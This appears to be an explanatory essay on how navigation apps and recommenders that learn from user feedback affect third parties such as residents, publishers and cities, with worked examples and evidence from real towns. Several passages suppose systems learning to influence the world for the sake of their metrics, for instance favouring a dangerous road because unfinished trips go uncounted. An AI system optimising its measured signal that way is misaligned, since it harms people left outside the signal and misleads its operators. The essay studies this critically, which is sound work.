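# How routing and recommendation systems that optimise user feedback can come to influence the world around them

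## What these systems optimise, and who else is affected

A route service, such as Google Maps or Waze, suggests a way to drive from one place to another. A recommender, such as the program behind a news feed or a video site, suggests what to read or watch next. Both choose among many options for one user, measure something about what that user then does, and use the measurements to choose better next time. The measured outcome that training tries to raise or lower is the *feedback signal*: travel time for a route service, say, or clicks, viewing time or ratings for a recommender. What the system has learned to do in each situation is its *decision rule*. (Machine-learning papers call this a policy, a word kept here for public policy.)

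The feedback signal covers users, but the system's suggestions also affect *third parties*, such as residents, other drivers, publishers and city governments, whose outcomes are not in the signal. A routing app that sends cars off the motorway brings traffic past people's homes, and a feed that favours short videos changes what a newspaper finds worth producing. If a change among third parties happens to improve the users' measurements, training may strengthen the behaviour that caused it, even though nobody asked the system to cause that change.

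### From a request to the next version

A route service starts with an origin, a destination, a map and an estimated speed for every stretch of road. It scores candidate routes and displays the best few. Suppose a driver has three ways across town, with predicted times of 21, 23 and 26 minutes. If the service scores routes on time alone, the 21-minute route ranks first. If it adds a three-minute penalty for unpaved road, and the 21-minute route includes some, that route scores 24 and the 23-minute route ranks first. During the drive, the phone reports its position, and the service records which roads the car took and when it arrived. The service uses these records to update its live speed estimates almost at once. At longer intervals, engineers also use them to refit the models that predict travel times and score routes.

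A recommender follows similar steps. It first narrows an enormous stock of posts or videos to a few hundred candidates. A model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, or how long they will watch it, and the feed shows the highest-scoring candidates first. The log of what the user did becomes training data. Some recommenders learn only to predict the next click, while others learn directly from the results of their own suggestions. Technology essayist Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when a high reward has followed it.

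In 2020, Google described how it predicts traffic and chooses routes. Its models combined live speeds with historical patterns for each road to predict traffic later in a trip. To choose a route, the service also weighed road surface and size, directness, official data on closures and tolls, and drivers' incident reports. By Google's own count, its arrival predictions had been accurate for over 97% of trips. When lockdowns cut traffic by up to half that year, engineers made the models give more weight to data from the previous two to four weeks. This helps the models adapt when traffic changes, but it also means that the effects of the service's own recent suggestions make up more of the data it learns from.

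The best route is not always the fastest. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) described how Google had begun to learn drivers' preferences from their trips. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the preferences that would explain what people did. A model computes a penalty for each stretch of road from features such as predicted duration, distance, surface and speed limit. Training compares the routes that the current penalties would produce with the routes people drove, and adjusts the penalties until the two agree more often. Google's servers then compute the penalty for every stretch once and store the results, and an ordinary graph search finds the path with the lowest total penalty for each request.

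The accompanying paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used two weeks of trips, 110 million for training and 10 million for evaluation. Worldwide, the fastest predicted route exactly matched the route drivers took in about 39% of cases. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns raised the match rate to 43%, and the learned costs raised it to about 50%. Barnes put the relative gain over the hand-tuned version at 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters. In Nottingham, Maps had been sending drivers on a long detour because of a gate across a private-looking road. The learned costs came to favour the road, since the gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through it.

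This work optimised for agreement with drivers' choices rather than for short journeys. The trips came from active navigation, in which the app gives people directions as they drive. A driver who simply follows those directions leaves a record that looks like a preference for the suggested route, so some of what the model learns probably reflects earlier suggestions. Those suggestions cannot account for everything it learns, or nobody would have driven through the Nottingham gate. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some costs that do not reflect what travellers want, though they attribute this to noisy and sub-optimal routes in general.

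Google's public descriptions of Maps today fit the same outline. Google's help page *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* lists the route taken among the data the app collects during navigation, and better navigation and faster alternatives among the uses. Google's *Data foundation*, a page for developers, describes how aggregated trips become live speeds and, over time, the historical pattern that defines "normal" traffic for a road. *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) reports over 5 million traffic updates a second and announces that Maps will now explain the trade-offs between alternative routes. Neither the help page nor the announcement gives the objective on which Google trains its current route scores, so the 2023 method is best treated as historical.

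### Side effects, feedback loops and learned influence

A *side effect* is any change the system causes in the world, whether or not it affects the feedback signal. For example, a route service sends commuters down a residential street, and the people who live there get noise and fumes. Or a news feed stops showing links to a local paper, and the paper lays off a reporter. The feedback signals in these cases, average travel time and click rate, may not change.

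A side effect becomes a *feedback loop* when it changes the data or the signal that the system later receives. The routing loop corrects itself, because the commuters on the residential street slow one another down, their phones report lower speeds, and the service stops sending people that way. A news feed can produce a loop that reinforces itself. The story at the top gets clicks because it is at the top, the log records those clicks as interest, and the next version ranks similar stories higher.

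*Learned influence* is a side effect that training or selection has reinforced because it improved the feedback signal. Suppose a decision rule crowds a junction and the city responds by widening it. Trips get shorter, so training keeps the rule. Or suppose a feed favours angry headlines and publishers respond by writing more of them. The larger supply raises clicks, and training strengthens the preference as a result. The system is now optimised partly to bring about the change in the city or in the publishers.

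The condition is narrower than it may look. A feed that favours angry headlines because users click on them today, out of today's supply, has a side effect on publishers and no learned influence over them. The difference lies in which gain the training followed, and a little calculus makes it exact. Treat the decision rule as a single dial, *r*, such as the penalty on small roads. Let *w* be the state of the world outside the system, and *F* the feedback signal, scored so that higher is better. Turning the dial changes *F* along two paths:

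$$\frac{dF}{dr} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial r} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw}{dr}$$

The first term is the direct gain with the world held fixed, and the second is the gain that comes through the world's response. A side effect exists whenever *dw/dr* is not zero. A feedback loop exists when the change in *w* also alters *F* or the data from which the system learns. Learned influence requires the training procedure to change *r* because of the second term. Training optimises the effect only in this last case, though the effect can also seriously harm people in the other cases.

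Google's 2023 method, taken as a single training run, could not follow the second term, because the trips were already recorded and changing the road costs could not alter them. Choosing between live versions is different because each version has consequences before anyone measures it. An *outer loop* is a slower process of this kind, automatic or human, that compares versions of a system and keeps those with the best results. Google has one. Barnes reported that the learned costs had also done well in live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old. Whether an outer loop can pick up gains that come through third parties depends on how the comparison works and how long it lasts.

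### Is a route service only a tool?

The best-known argument that Google Maps is harmless in this respect comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, and Maps was his example of a tool. It scores routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the answer can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but he argued that no such function drives the program, so nothing would lead it to "trick" anybody.

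The stronger half of Karnofsky's case concerns the structure of software. On his account, an agent calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing set of data, and then executes that action. A tool runs the same calculation and then summarises it for a person, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever comes after it in most modern software, so they can leave execution out. Neither the calculation nor the summary is an instruction to increase the parameter in the world. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect such mistakes to add up to a deception. Some people worried that a tool would need to go out and gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed, and if more would help,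 it can display a message saying so and leave the decision to a person.

Karnofsky's argument is hard to fault for a single request, because a search for the shortest path over stored road weights contains nothing about a driver's beliefs or a city's budget. The argument is weaker on where the weights and the data came from. The data set he describes is fixed at the moment of calculation, but next month's data will include the results of this month's answers.

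Branwen argued that taking the execution step out of the code does not take it out of the world, because people carry it out. Countless drivers follow the directions that Maps and Waze display, which makes them what he called "appendages" of the tool and changes traffic patterns. The more people trust a tool, the less they examine each answer, and a summary can leave out the drawback that matters most. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a related point in passing: if people consult a tool often and always follow its advice, they have indirectly turned it into an agent. One reader objected there that Google Maps does not give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

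The objection has some force against the post, which was about far more capable systems, but much less against Branwen, whose argument required only that drivers follow directions. Still, his reply establishes only a side effect. He had in mind that finding each driver's route separately can make everyone slower, as in Braess's paradox, where adding a road lengthens every trip. This happens because the calculation leaves out the combined effect of the routes it recommends. A system could learn to exert influence only if its training in some way took that combined effect into account.

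A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another LessWrong thread, identified where this could enter. Karnofsky's tool has to predict what would follow from each option, but it could be predicting what happens if a person takes the action or what happens if the program *outputs* the action. "If this car takes Mill Lane, it arrives in 22 minutes" is a prediction about a road. "If the app displays Mill Lane, trips will average 22 minutes" is also about everyone who sees the display and anyone who reacts to them. A system that learns from outcomes measured after its own suggestions is estimating something closer to the second, whatever its designers intended.

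Another contributor to the LessWrong debate imagined a future version of such a service that gives people different routes to prevent congestion and tracks which routes they actually use. It combines this with data on their habits and favourite places, and feeds everything to an algorithm that improves itself on feedback. When a user asks for a route from X to Y, the algorithm looks for the set of suggestions that works best overall, given the data on that user and everyone else nearby. It might learn to take people past places where they like to stop. It might even learn to favour roads with more accidents, if unfinished trips don't count against it. For example, if the service sends 100 cars down a fast, dangerous road, and 98 arrive in 30 minutes while two crash, it records an average of 30 minutes if it counts only the cars that arrive.

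The counter-reply was that Maps does not manipulate users because its calculation has no variables for how they react to its output or what they then do in the world, so it cannot optimise over them. That seems right for a route search in 2012, but parts of it are now out of date. Maps now records the route each navigating user takes, and the Ask Maps feature that Daniel announced tailors its answers to places a user has searched for or saved. Routing for the whole network, an idea raised in the comment thread, has also been studied by two Google Research engineers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) demonstrated how network-aware routing in navigation apps affects the network's efficiency. But personalising restaurant advice is very different from modelling how drivers respond to being diverted, and none of this shows that Maps models its users' reactions to its suggestions,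 still less that it exploits them.

A more serious problem with the counter-reply is its assumption that a system must represent a reaction to benefit from it. Suppose a company runs one scoring rule for a year in one city and a different rule in a similar city, then keeps whichever gave the shorter trips. If one rule did better because of how drivers or the city council responded to it, the company will keep that rule, even if no variable in the software represents the response. The lack of a user model therefore makes deliberate trickery implausible but does not rule out learned influence. Whether real training procedures find such gains is an empirical question. Karnofsky's argument does not settle it, because it concerns what happens between a question and its answer.

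### A 14-mile traffic jam

Large-scale harm is not evidence that a system has learned to influence the world around it. A hypothetical incident report, written for an online discussion of when a software failure counts as misalignment, illustrates this. In the report, a company changes its navigation app in four ways. The app now slightly prefers routes with fewer turns, takes into account collisions reported on social media, steers users more aggressively away from predicted congestion, and shows fewer alternative routes. The changes do well in tests on historical and simulated traffic, and most users like each one in A/B tests.

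One January day, seven collisions occur within half an hour on an icy road out of a ski resort. The app diverts drivers to a county road that is about 19 miles shorter than the next best option but has little winter maintenance and a listed capacity of 400 vehicles an hour. The company's safeguard checks that the traffic diverted by any one collision fits the road that receives it. But the software assigns each diverted car to one of the seven collisions, spread almost evenly, and gives each collision its own allowance of 400, so together they permit 2,800 vehicles an hour, seven times what the road can carry. Over two hours, some 5,000 vehicles turn onto it. The jam reaches 14 miles, cars break down, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow. The road has no mobile reception, so the app receives no data about the jam from phones there and keeps sending cars.

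The side effect here was very large. The lack of a feedback loop made it worse, because data on slow speeds from the county road would have led the app to stop sending drivers there. Learned influence played no part, since no training run or product test had rewarded the app for filling that road. The four changes passed their tests because users liked them on ordinary days. The stranded people were mostly the app's own users, and the company would have wanted their trips to count as dreadful. Engineers could fix the fault by adding up the diversions from all collisions before comparing the total with the road's capacity, and nothing in the training would counteract the fix.

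Suppose instead that phones without reception never report an arrival, and that the company drops unfinished trips from its averages and retrains on the rest. The data then includes the cars that got through quickly before the jam but not the ones that got stuck, so the county road looks fast. The next version sends more traffic there on the next icy day, and its measured travel times improve again because the worst trips are again missing. Nobody at the company intended this, and no part of the program represents a stranded driver. But training would now reinforce the diversion *because* of its effect on the measurements, and adding up the cars correctly would no longer be enough to fix the problem.

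## A worked case: a route service and a city's road upgrades

Travel times on the icy county road looked shorter only because data were missing. A service can also gain from a real improvement that somebody else makes.

A hypothetical service guides 1,000 trips a day across a city. The highway takes 20 minutes and a local road takes 26. If 400 guided trips a day use the local road for 90 days, the city upgrades it, and it then takes 15 minutes for up to 400 trips a day. The feedback signal is the average travel time of the guided trips.

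If the service gives every driver the fastest route, all 1,000 take the highway, the average stays at 20.0 minutes and the upgrade never happens. Suppose it sends 400 of them down the local road instead. The averages before and after the upgrade are:

$$\frac{600\times 20+400\times 26}{1000}=22.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{600\times 20+400\times 15}{1000}=18.0$$

For the first 90 days, users lose 2.4 minutes per trip, or 2,400 minutes a day in total, which adds up to 216,000 minutes. From day 91 they gain 2.0 minutes per trip, or 2,000 minutes a day. Dividing 216,000 by 2,000 gives 108 days, so users recover the loss by the end of day 198 and are ahead from then on. A test that ended within the first 90 days would show only the loss.

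The diversion affects the feedback signal in two ways. With the road as it is, the diversion adds 2.4 minutes to each trip. The city's response then cuts the trip by 4.4 minutes, from 22.4 to 18.0. The service has learned to influence the city only if training strengthened the diversion because of that 4.4-minute reduction.

The service has to do something unusual only in the first 90 days. After the upgrade, the local road is the fastest route, and a service that took no account of the city would also send 400 drivers there. Someone who checked the suggestions on day 150 would find nothing wrong with them. In an online discussion of Google Maps, a commenter called futo made the general point that users read their own answers, which give no insight into what the service is doing overall.

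### How far ahead the service must look

Whether the diversion is worthwhile depends on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future outcomes count when a decision is scored. If outcomes count equally up to a cut-off date and not at all afterwards, the diversion is worthwhile only when the cut-off is later than day 198.

Many learning systems use discounting instead. As Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, explain, this shrinks the weight of an outcome by a constant factor for each step of delay. Call the daily factor γ, a number below 1. An endless stream of one minute a day is then worth 1/(1 − γ), and the same stream starting 90 days late is worth γ⁹⁰ times as much. The diversion costs 2.4 minutes per trip every day from the start, and the upgrade returns 4.4 minutes every day from day 91, so the strategy pays if

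$$\frac{4.4\,\gamma^{90}}{1-\gamma}>\frac{2.4}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma>\left(\frac{2.4}{4.4}\right)^{1/90}\approx 0.993$$

With a discount factor of 0.993, an outcome's weight halves roughly every 100 days. A slightly lower factor of 0.99 gives an outcome on day 91 a weight of only about 0.40, below the minimum of 0.545 that the strategy requires.

Some recommenders do look this far ahead. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a system that works in daily steps and aims at effects over "multiple months". It assumes that a fixed share of users stays active from one day to the next, and uses that share as the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.993, about 0.7% of users would leave each day and the average user would stay for about five months. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*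 (2026), on recommending Pins, defines an ideal objective that also includes a discount factor and is based on whether a user returns or acts within a set time after a recommendation.

The effect of a discount factor depends on its time step. The system in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) discounts rewards only from one session to the next, not between requests in the same session, because otherwise the reward for later visits would almost vanish. If people opened such an app five times a day, a 90-day delay would span 450 sessions, and the threshold of 0.993 per day would become about 0.9987 per session. An auditor who is told only that the discount factor is 0.995 cannot tell whether it exceeds the threshold, because 0.995 is above the daily figure but below the per-session one.

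All three systems look ahead only to what their own users will do, and a city's response is much harder to learn. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) use the term exogenous feedback for changes that a deployed system causes in the domain around it. A learner that could predict these changes could in principle account for them, but they doubt that this is possible in practice, because the learner would need rich enough observations as well as a long enough horizon. A high discount factor raises the value of routing that leads to a road upgrade, but the service would still need some way to discover that routing.

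### Costs outside the signal

The upgrade also affects 1,000 people who cross the local road every day, on foot or from side streets. Traffic is faster after the upgrade, and each of them spends 2.5 more minutes a day waiting to cross.

| | Days 1–90 | From day 91 | In the feedback signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided users | lose 2,400 minutes a day | gain 2,000 minutes a day | yes |
| People crossing the road | no change | lose 2,500 minutes a day | no |
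| City | no change | has paid for the works | no |

From day 91, the two groups together lose a net 500 minutes a day. Over the first year, users save a net 334,000 minutes despite the bad start, while the people crossing lose 687,500. The signal includes only the effect on users, so by the service's measure the year is a success, with an average trip of 19.1 minutes instead of 20.

An upgrade of this kind could also be worthwhile. If each person crossing lost half a minute instead of 2.5 minutes, the upgrade would save 1,500 minutes a day overall, and the city might be glad to have built it. The signal would be the same in both cases, so training would reinforce the diversion equally.

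Gilbert and colleagues raise a similar worry about fleets of self-driving cars in their white paper. A fleet whose software rates certain highways as safer or more efficient will wear potholes into them, and public bodies may have to support the routes and road layouts that suit the fleet. This is a forecast about fleets large enough to dominate a city's traffic, and the paper reports no case of it.

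### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the city reacts as described. Traffic counts do affect decisions about public works. Texas requires an engineering study to determine whether a junction needs traffic lights, and TxDOT's *TMUTCD Signal Warrant Analysis Guidelines* list vehicle volumes over four and eight hours among the factors. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) also compares approaching traffic with such criteria. The counts may even come from the service, since Google Cloud offers road agencies vehicle counts from Maps for uses that include urban planning. But engineering studies weigh traffic along with other factors, so heavy traffic does not automatically lead to an upgrade. A city can also respond with speed bumps, as Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) described. If the service waits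 until day 90 for an upgrade before going back to the highway, an upgrade would bring a gain of 550,000 minutes over the rest of the year. The chance of an upgrade must therefore be above 39% to justify risking 216,000 minutes.

Ninety days is also very fast for roadworks. For any delay of *D* days, recovery takes another 1.2 × *D* days, because the daily loss is 1.2 times the daily gain. If the city took two years, users would break even only about four years and five months after the start, and the daily discount factor would have to exceed 0.9992.

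The comparison also assumes that the city would not have upgraded the road without the diversion. If the city had already planned the upgrade, the diversion would only make it happen sooner, and would have to do so by more than 108 days to produce a net gain.

Travel times in the example do not depend on traffic, apart from the limit of 400 trips on the upgraded road. Real roads slow down as they fill, and Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes models of this relation, called congestion functions. Including congestion could make users break even earlier or later. If the highway travel time fell to 19 minutes once 400 trips had moved to the other road, the initial loss would shrink to 1.8 minutes per trip, the later gain would rise to 2.6, and users would break even on day 153. If the extra cars raised the local road's travel time to 30 minutes before the upgrade, users would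 not break even until day 270.

The example also ignores drivers outside the service, who would notice a 15-minute road too. Rival services would detect it as well, and their users would benefit without having gone through the 90 days. If these extra drivers slowed the road to 18 minutes, the gain would fall to 0.8 minutes per trip and break-even would move to day 360. At 20 minutes there would be no gain. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models part of this, with a fraction of drivers following live advice and a supply-and-demand mechanism on the roads.

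The service must also guide enough trips, and drivers must follow its suggestions. If only half of them do, it has to suggest the local road to 800 people to get 400 onto it, and a service with 300 trips a day could never trigger the upgrade. In simulations with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) varied the share of vehicles that followed the advice and found that recommendations substantially changed which roads the traffic used. In a much gentler real-world intervention, Arora and Kreidieh had Google Maps steer drivers away from about 100 congested stretches in each of 10 US cities. This changed the suggested route on under 2% of trips, and speeds on those stretches rose by about 2% for users and non-users alike. But those drivers got alternatives with similar travel times, whereas the 400 in the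 example get a route that is six minutes slower.

Drivers may not put up with that for three months. They can check another app, and if they leave, the service loses the users it was counting on to enjoy the upgrade. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, suggests that a route planner should guarantee that no user would do better by ignoring its advice. A service that followed this rule could not divert the 400 drivers, since all of them would do better on the highway, but it could still send drivers along the road once the city had upgraded it.

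### Tracing influence in other systems

The same reasoning works for any system that learns from its users, if someone answers five questions about it.

1. Who reacts to the system's outputs? This includes people who never use it, and people who react only to what its users do, as the city did.
2. What can they change? The changes to look for are those that outlast a single suggestion, such as a road, a law, a price or the stock of things to recommend.
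3. How long does the change take? Compare the delay, plus the time needed to recover any early loss, with the system's horizon and with the time between versions.
4. Does the change return to the signal, and in which direction? If it does not, training has nothing to reinforce.
5. Who bears costs that the signal leaves out? Estimate these in the same units as the users' gain where possible.

To answer the fourth question, it helps to know how a change can feed back into the service. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes five types of loop in automated decisions and checks the scheme against 24 papers, or 27 in a later version in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). One type, the sampling loop, changes who appears in the data. For example, a faster local road might attract people who used to take the train, and the service would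 then be averaging over different trips.

An outsider will rarely have all the answers, but a company could write them down. In *Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues propose a documentation template in which designers state which affected parties' interests are out of scope, which dynamics they have left out of the optimisation, and which measures they monitor but do not reward. In this example, an honest list of those measures would include how long people wait to cross the local road.

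When a news feed learns from clicks, the people who react are publishers, independent creators and the journalists who work to publishers' targets. They can rewrite a headline within the hour, choose different subjects within weeks, and hire or lay off staff over a year or more. Gilbert and colleagues note in their white paper that journalists already face routine pressure to create and alter stories according to metrics, and that video recommendations might push creators towards outrage and conspiracy. These changes do affect later click data, because the feed then chooses from the new stories. The harms that don't show up in that data fall on people who never open the feed but read the same newspapers, and on the people the stories are about.

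The two cases differ most on the third question. Suppose a feed loses 2.4% of its clicks by promoting a kind of story that few publishers yet produce well, then gains 2.0% over its old level once publishers have learned to produce it. The ratio of loss to gain is the same as for the road. But if publishers adapt in two weeks, the feed breaks even on day 31 instead of day 198, and a daily discount factor of 0.96 is enough to make the promotion worthwhile.

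Designers may also have good reasons to make a feed's recommender plan further ahead. The same white paper describes research on recommenders that do this to keep content providers satisfied as well as users. Such a system's objective would include publishers' reactions by design, which could make it treat them better but would also give it an incentive to influence what they produce.

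## What navigation apps have done to roads and to public decisions

The worked example assumed that the city would upgrade its road. A real route service could learn to influence a city in this way only if its suggestions moved traffic, the traffic changed a public decision, the decision changed the travel times that the service measures, and training or selection then changed its decision rule. There is good evidence that suggestions move traffic and that towns react to it. The evidence that these reactions change the measured travel times is weaker, and nobody appears to have shown that they have changed a service's decision rule.

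### From suggestion to traffic

Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is a country road barely wide enough for two small cars to pass. It carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day, according to the town's police chief in *You Can Get There From Here* (Communications of the ACM). Whenever an accident held up the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, including full-sized buses and trucks with 50-foot trailers. At least three of the heavy vehicles bottomed out and needed a tow.

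News reports describe similar problems in many places. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened about 3,000 news articles from 2010 to 2023 and kept 90, each describing a separate problem attributed to navigation technology. In 59 of them, the apps had moved traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts. Congestion came up in 34 articles, heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads in 21, and accidents in nine. The articles are good evidence that apps divert traffic, but they can't show how often. Newspapers rarely write about streets that an app has made quieter, and residents who blame an app for traffic may be wrong about the cause.

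Sending every driver along the fastest route can also slow everyone down, including the drivers who follow the advice. The standard illustration is Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and so does the road from B to End. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes

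$$\frac{2000}{100}+45=65\text{ minutes}$$

Now somebody opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B, so everyone begins by driving to A. For the same reason, everyone then crosses to B and finishes on the other narrow road. Each trip now takes

$$\frac{4000}{100}+\frac{4000}{100}=80\text{ minutes}$$

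A driver who went back to the old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. In one of the real cases that fit, New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 and congestion in the area went down.

A route service can tell drivers about existing links. Suppose drivers find out about the link from A to B only from an app. If *k* drivers use the app, they all take the link, and the rest split evenly between the two old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + *k*/2 cars, so app users need 40 + *k*/100 minutes and everyone else needs 65 + *k*/200 minutes.

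| App users | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

With 500 users, the average trip time is as low as it can be on these roads. With 2,000, users' trips are still five minutes shorter than the original 65, but other drivers' trips are ten minutes longer. A company that measured only its own users would count this as a success. Once everyone has the app, every trip takes 15 minutes longer than if nobody had known about the link.

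### Why the studies disagree

Google's best-known estimate of how Maps affects traffic is favourable. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated one December day in 2020 on 45,000 stretches of road in Salt Lake City. They estimated the day's trips from phone location histories and the city's traffic counters. In the baseline, cars took routes that people had actually driven. In the comparison, a random subset of cars instead took the fastest route, based on simulated traffic speeds updated every ten minutes. The size of this subset matched the number of navigation requests that Google Maps had received. Cars in the subset saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO₂ emissions. Those whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%.

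The paper reports results only for the rerouted cars. Other drivers may have gained from emptier roads or lost time like the non-users in the table. To avoid exaggerating the benefit, the researchers dropped trips that lasted more than 20 minutes or more than twice as long as the shortest path, but this would hide any serious jam the rerouting caused. On the other hand, some drivers in the baseline were probably already following an app, which would make the measured gain too small.

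*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and measured the total emissions of all cars as the share following a navigation service's advice rose from zero to 100%. The other cars took randomly altered versions of the fastest route, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. The advice mostly reduced emissions in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the result depended on how many drivers followed it. In Rome, emissions with Google's routes were lowest when 40% of cars followed them, and at full adoption were 2.2% higher than with no advice. With Bing's routes, full adoption raised emissions by 9.1%. In Milan, Google's routes still cut emissions by about a fifth when every car followed them.

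The difference seems to depend on where the advice sends the cars. When every car followed the advice, cars used between 4% and 14% fewer stretches of road, depending on the city and the service. In Florence, they converged on a main road with room for more traffic, but in Rome they converged on roads that were already busy. The same pattern appeared on an artificial grid. When all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as the routes became more alike. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the benefit levelled off because the fastest routes of both streams met at the same junctions.

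The Salt Lake City result and the Rome result can therefore both be right. Google's study covered a day with light pandemic traffic, rerouted only a fraction of the cars and included only those cars in its results. Arora and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned, but the Italian results suggest that this depends on how many drivers follow the advice and which roads have room.

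Routing for lower emissions gives similarly mixed results. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) simulated a bypass 6% longer than the direct road. In light traffic, sending cars along the bypass made no measurable difference across the fleet. In heavy traffic, queues raised the travel time on the direct road from 161 to 339 seconds, and diverting most of one stream produced a measurable saving across the fleet. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) describes earlier work in which wider use of eco-routing raised emissions in some cities and lowered them in others. In the Italian simulations, TomTom's eco-routing option followed much the same pattern as the ordinary services.

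A company's estimate of the fuel its routes save can easily leave out their effects on other drivers. Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025) estimates that fuel-efficient routes saved 2.1 million litres of fuel in Brazil in September 2025. The calculation adds up the differences in predicted fuel use between each chosen route and the fastest one. It does not account for how the diverted cars affected everyone else's fuel use.

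The simulations also differ from the newspaper reports on where the traffic goes. In the Florence simulations, the share of emissions on highways and main roads doubled from 18% to 36% as adoption rose from zero to 100%, whereas the complaints in the newspapers come from people on small streets. This is probably because the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services had to assume typical traffic. On a typical day the main road is usually fastest, and Hall Lane fills up when something has gone wrong on the interstate. The researchers think their figures probably understate the real effect, because services and drivers continually adapt to one another. They may be right, but live data can also spread traffic out, and a simulation based on typical traffic misses that effect.

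Fewer studies measure what people actually did. In Google's ten-city experiment, small diversions slightly raised speeds on congested stretches. *Navigating Change* (Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, 2026) examined the effect of real-time public transport tracking, which Google Maps introduced at different times across 128 transit systems. Ridership per person was 14% higher three years after tracking arrived, and commuting surveys showed people switching from cars. Tracking in other apps had much smaller effects.

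This evidence concerns timetables and delays rather than car routes, and a transit agency that starts sharing live data may also be improving its service in other ways. Still, it suggests that an app may change how many people drive, which the car simulations leave out because they treat the number of car trips as fixed.

### From traffic to public decision

The best-known reaction to app traffic came from Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through its narrow streets, until residents could not get out of their driveways, according to Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues' *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, a workshop version of the Italian study. Leonia responded in January 2018 by closing about 60 side streets to non-residents during rush hours. Later that year, a state judge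 struck down the closures because the town had not obtained approval from New Jersey's transport department.

Newtown chose a milder remedy, making Hall Lane one-way after studying the traffic for about a year. The police chief reported that this had helped end the problem there and had not yet moved it to neighbouring streets. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow cars.

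In the articles that Schade and colleagues collected, these measures include closing streets (ten articles), adding signs (nine), lowering speed limits (seven), banning turns (six) and removing streets from the apps (five). The articles reported that 19 of the 26 measures that governments had tried succeeded, compared with one of the six that residents had tried. Residents had put up home-made signs, asked for their streets to come off the map, or reported accidents that had not happened. These success rates rest on what reporters heard at the time, so a measure that later failed without being reported would still count as a success.

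Mitch Bolinsky, who represents Newtown in the state legislature, wanted to regulate the apps themselves. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Global Positioning Systems and Navigation Applications* (2025), which he introduced, would have prohibited companies from proposing routes that "detour heavy motor vehicle traffic from commuter routes onto local roads". It is unclear from the one-sentence text whether "heavy" describes the vehicles or the amount of traffic. The bill went to the Transportation Committee on 9 January 2025 and got no further. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists it as dead on 4 June. A second proposal, which would also have required information about height restrictions, died the same day, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Regulating The Operation Of Global Positioning Systems And Navigation Applications* (2025). A bill with nearly the same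 title as Bolinsky's had appeared in January 2023, according to LegiPlex's *An Act Concerning Global Positioning Systems And Other Navigation Applications* (2023).

Supporters of such a law could point out that the information it needs already exists. Since 2011, western Connecticut has had a diversion plan that keeps traffic on state roads when something blocks the interstate, and the state could give it to the app companies. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a transport research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the idea harder to carry out than it sounds, because the algorithms recalculate routes while people are driving, which leaves little time for other calculations. Her colleague Ismaeel Babur said that a useful rule would have to distinguish people who live, work or make deliveries on a street from those passing through. Routing by purpose is a much harder problem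 than finding the fastest path. A simple ban on small roads would avoid that problem, but it would inconvenience some of the people it was meant to help.

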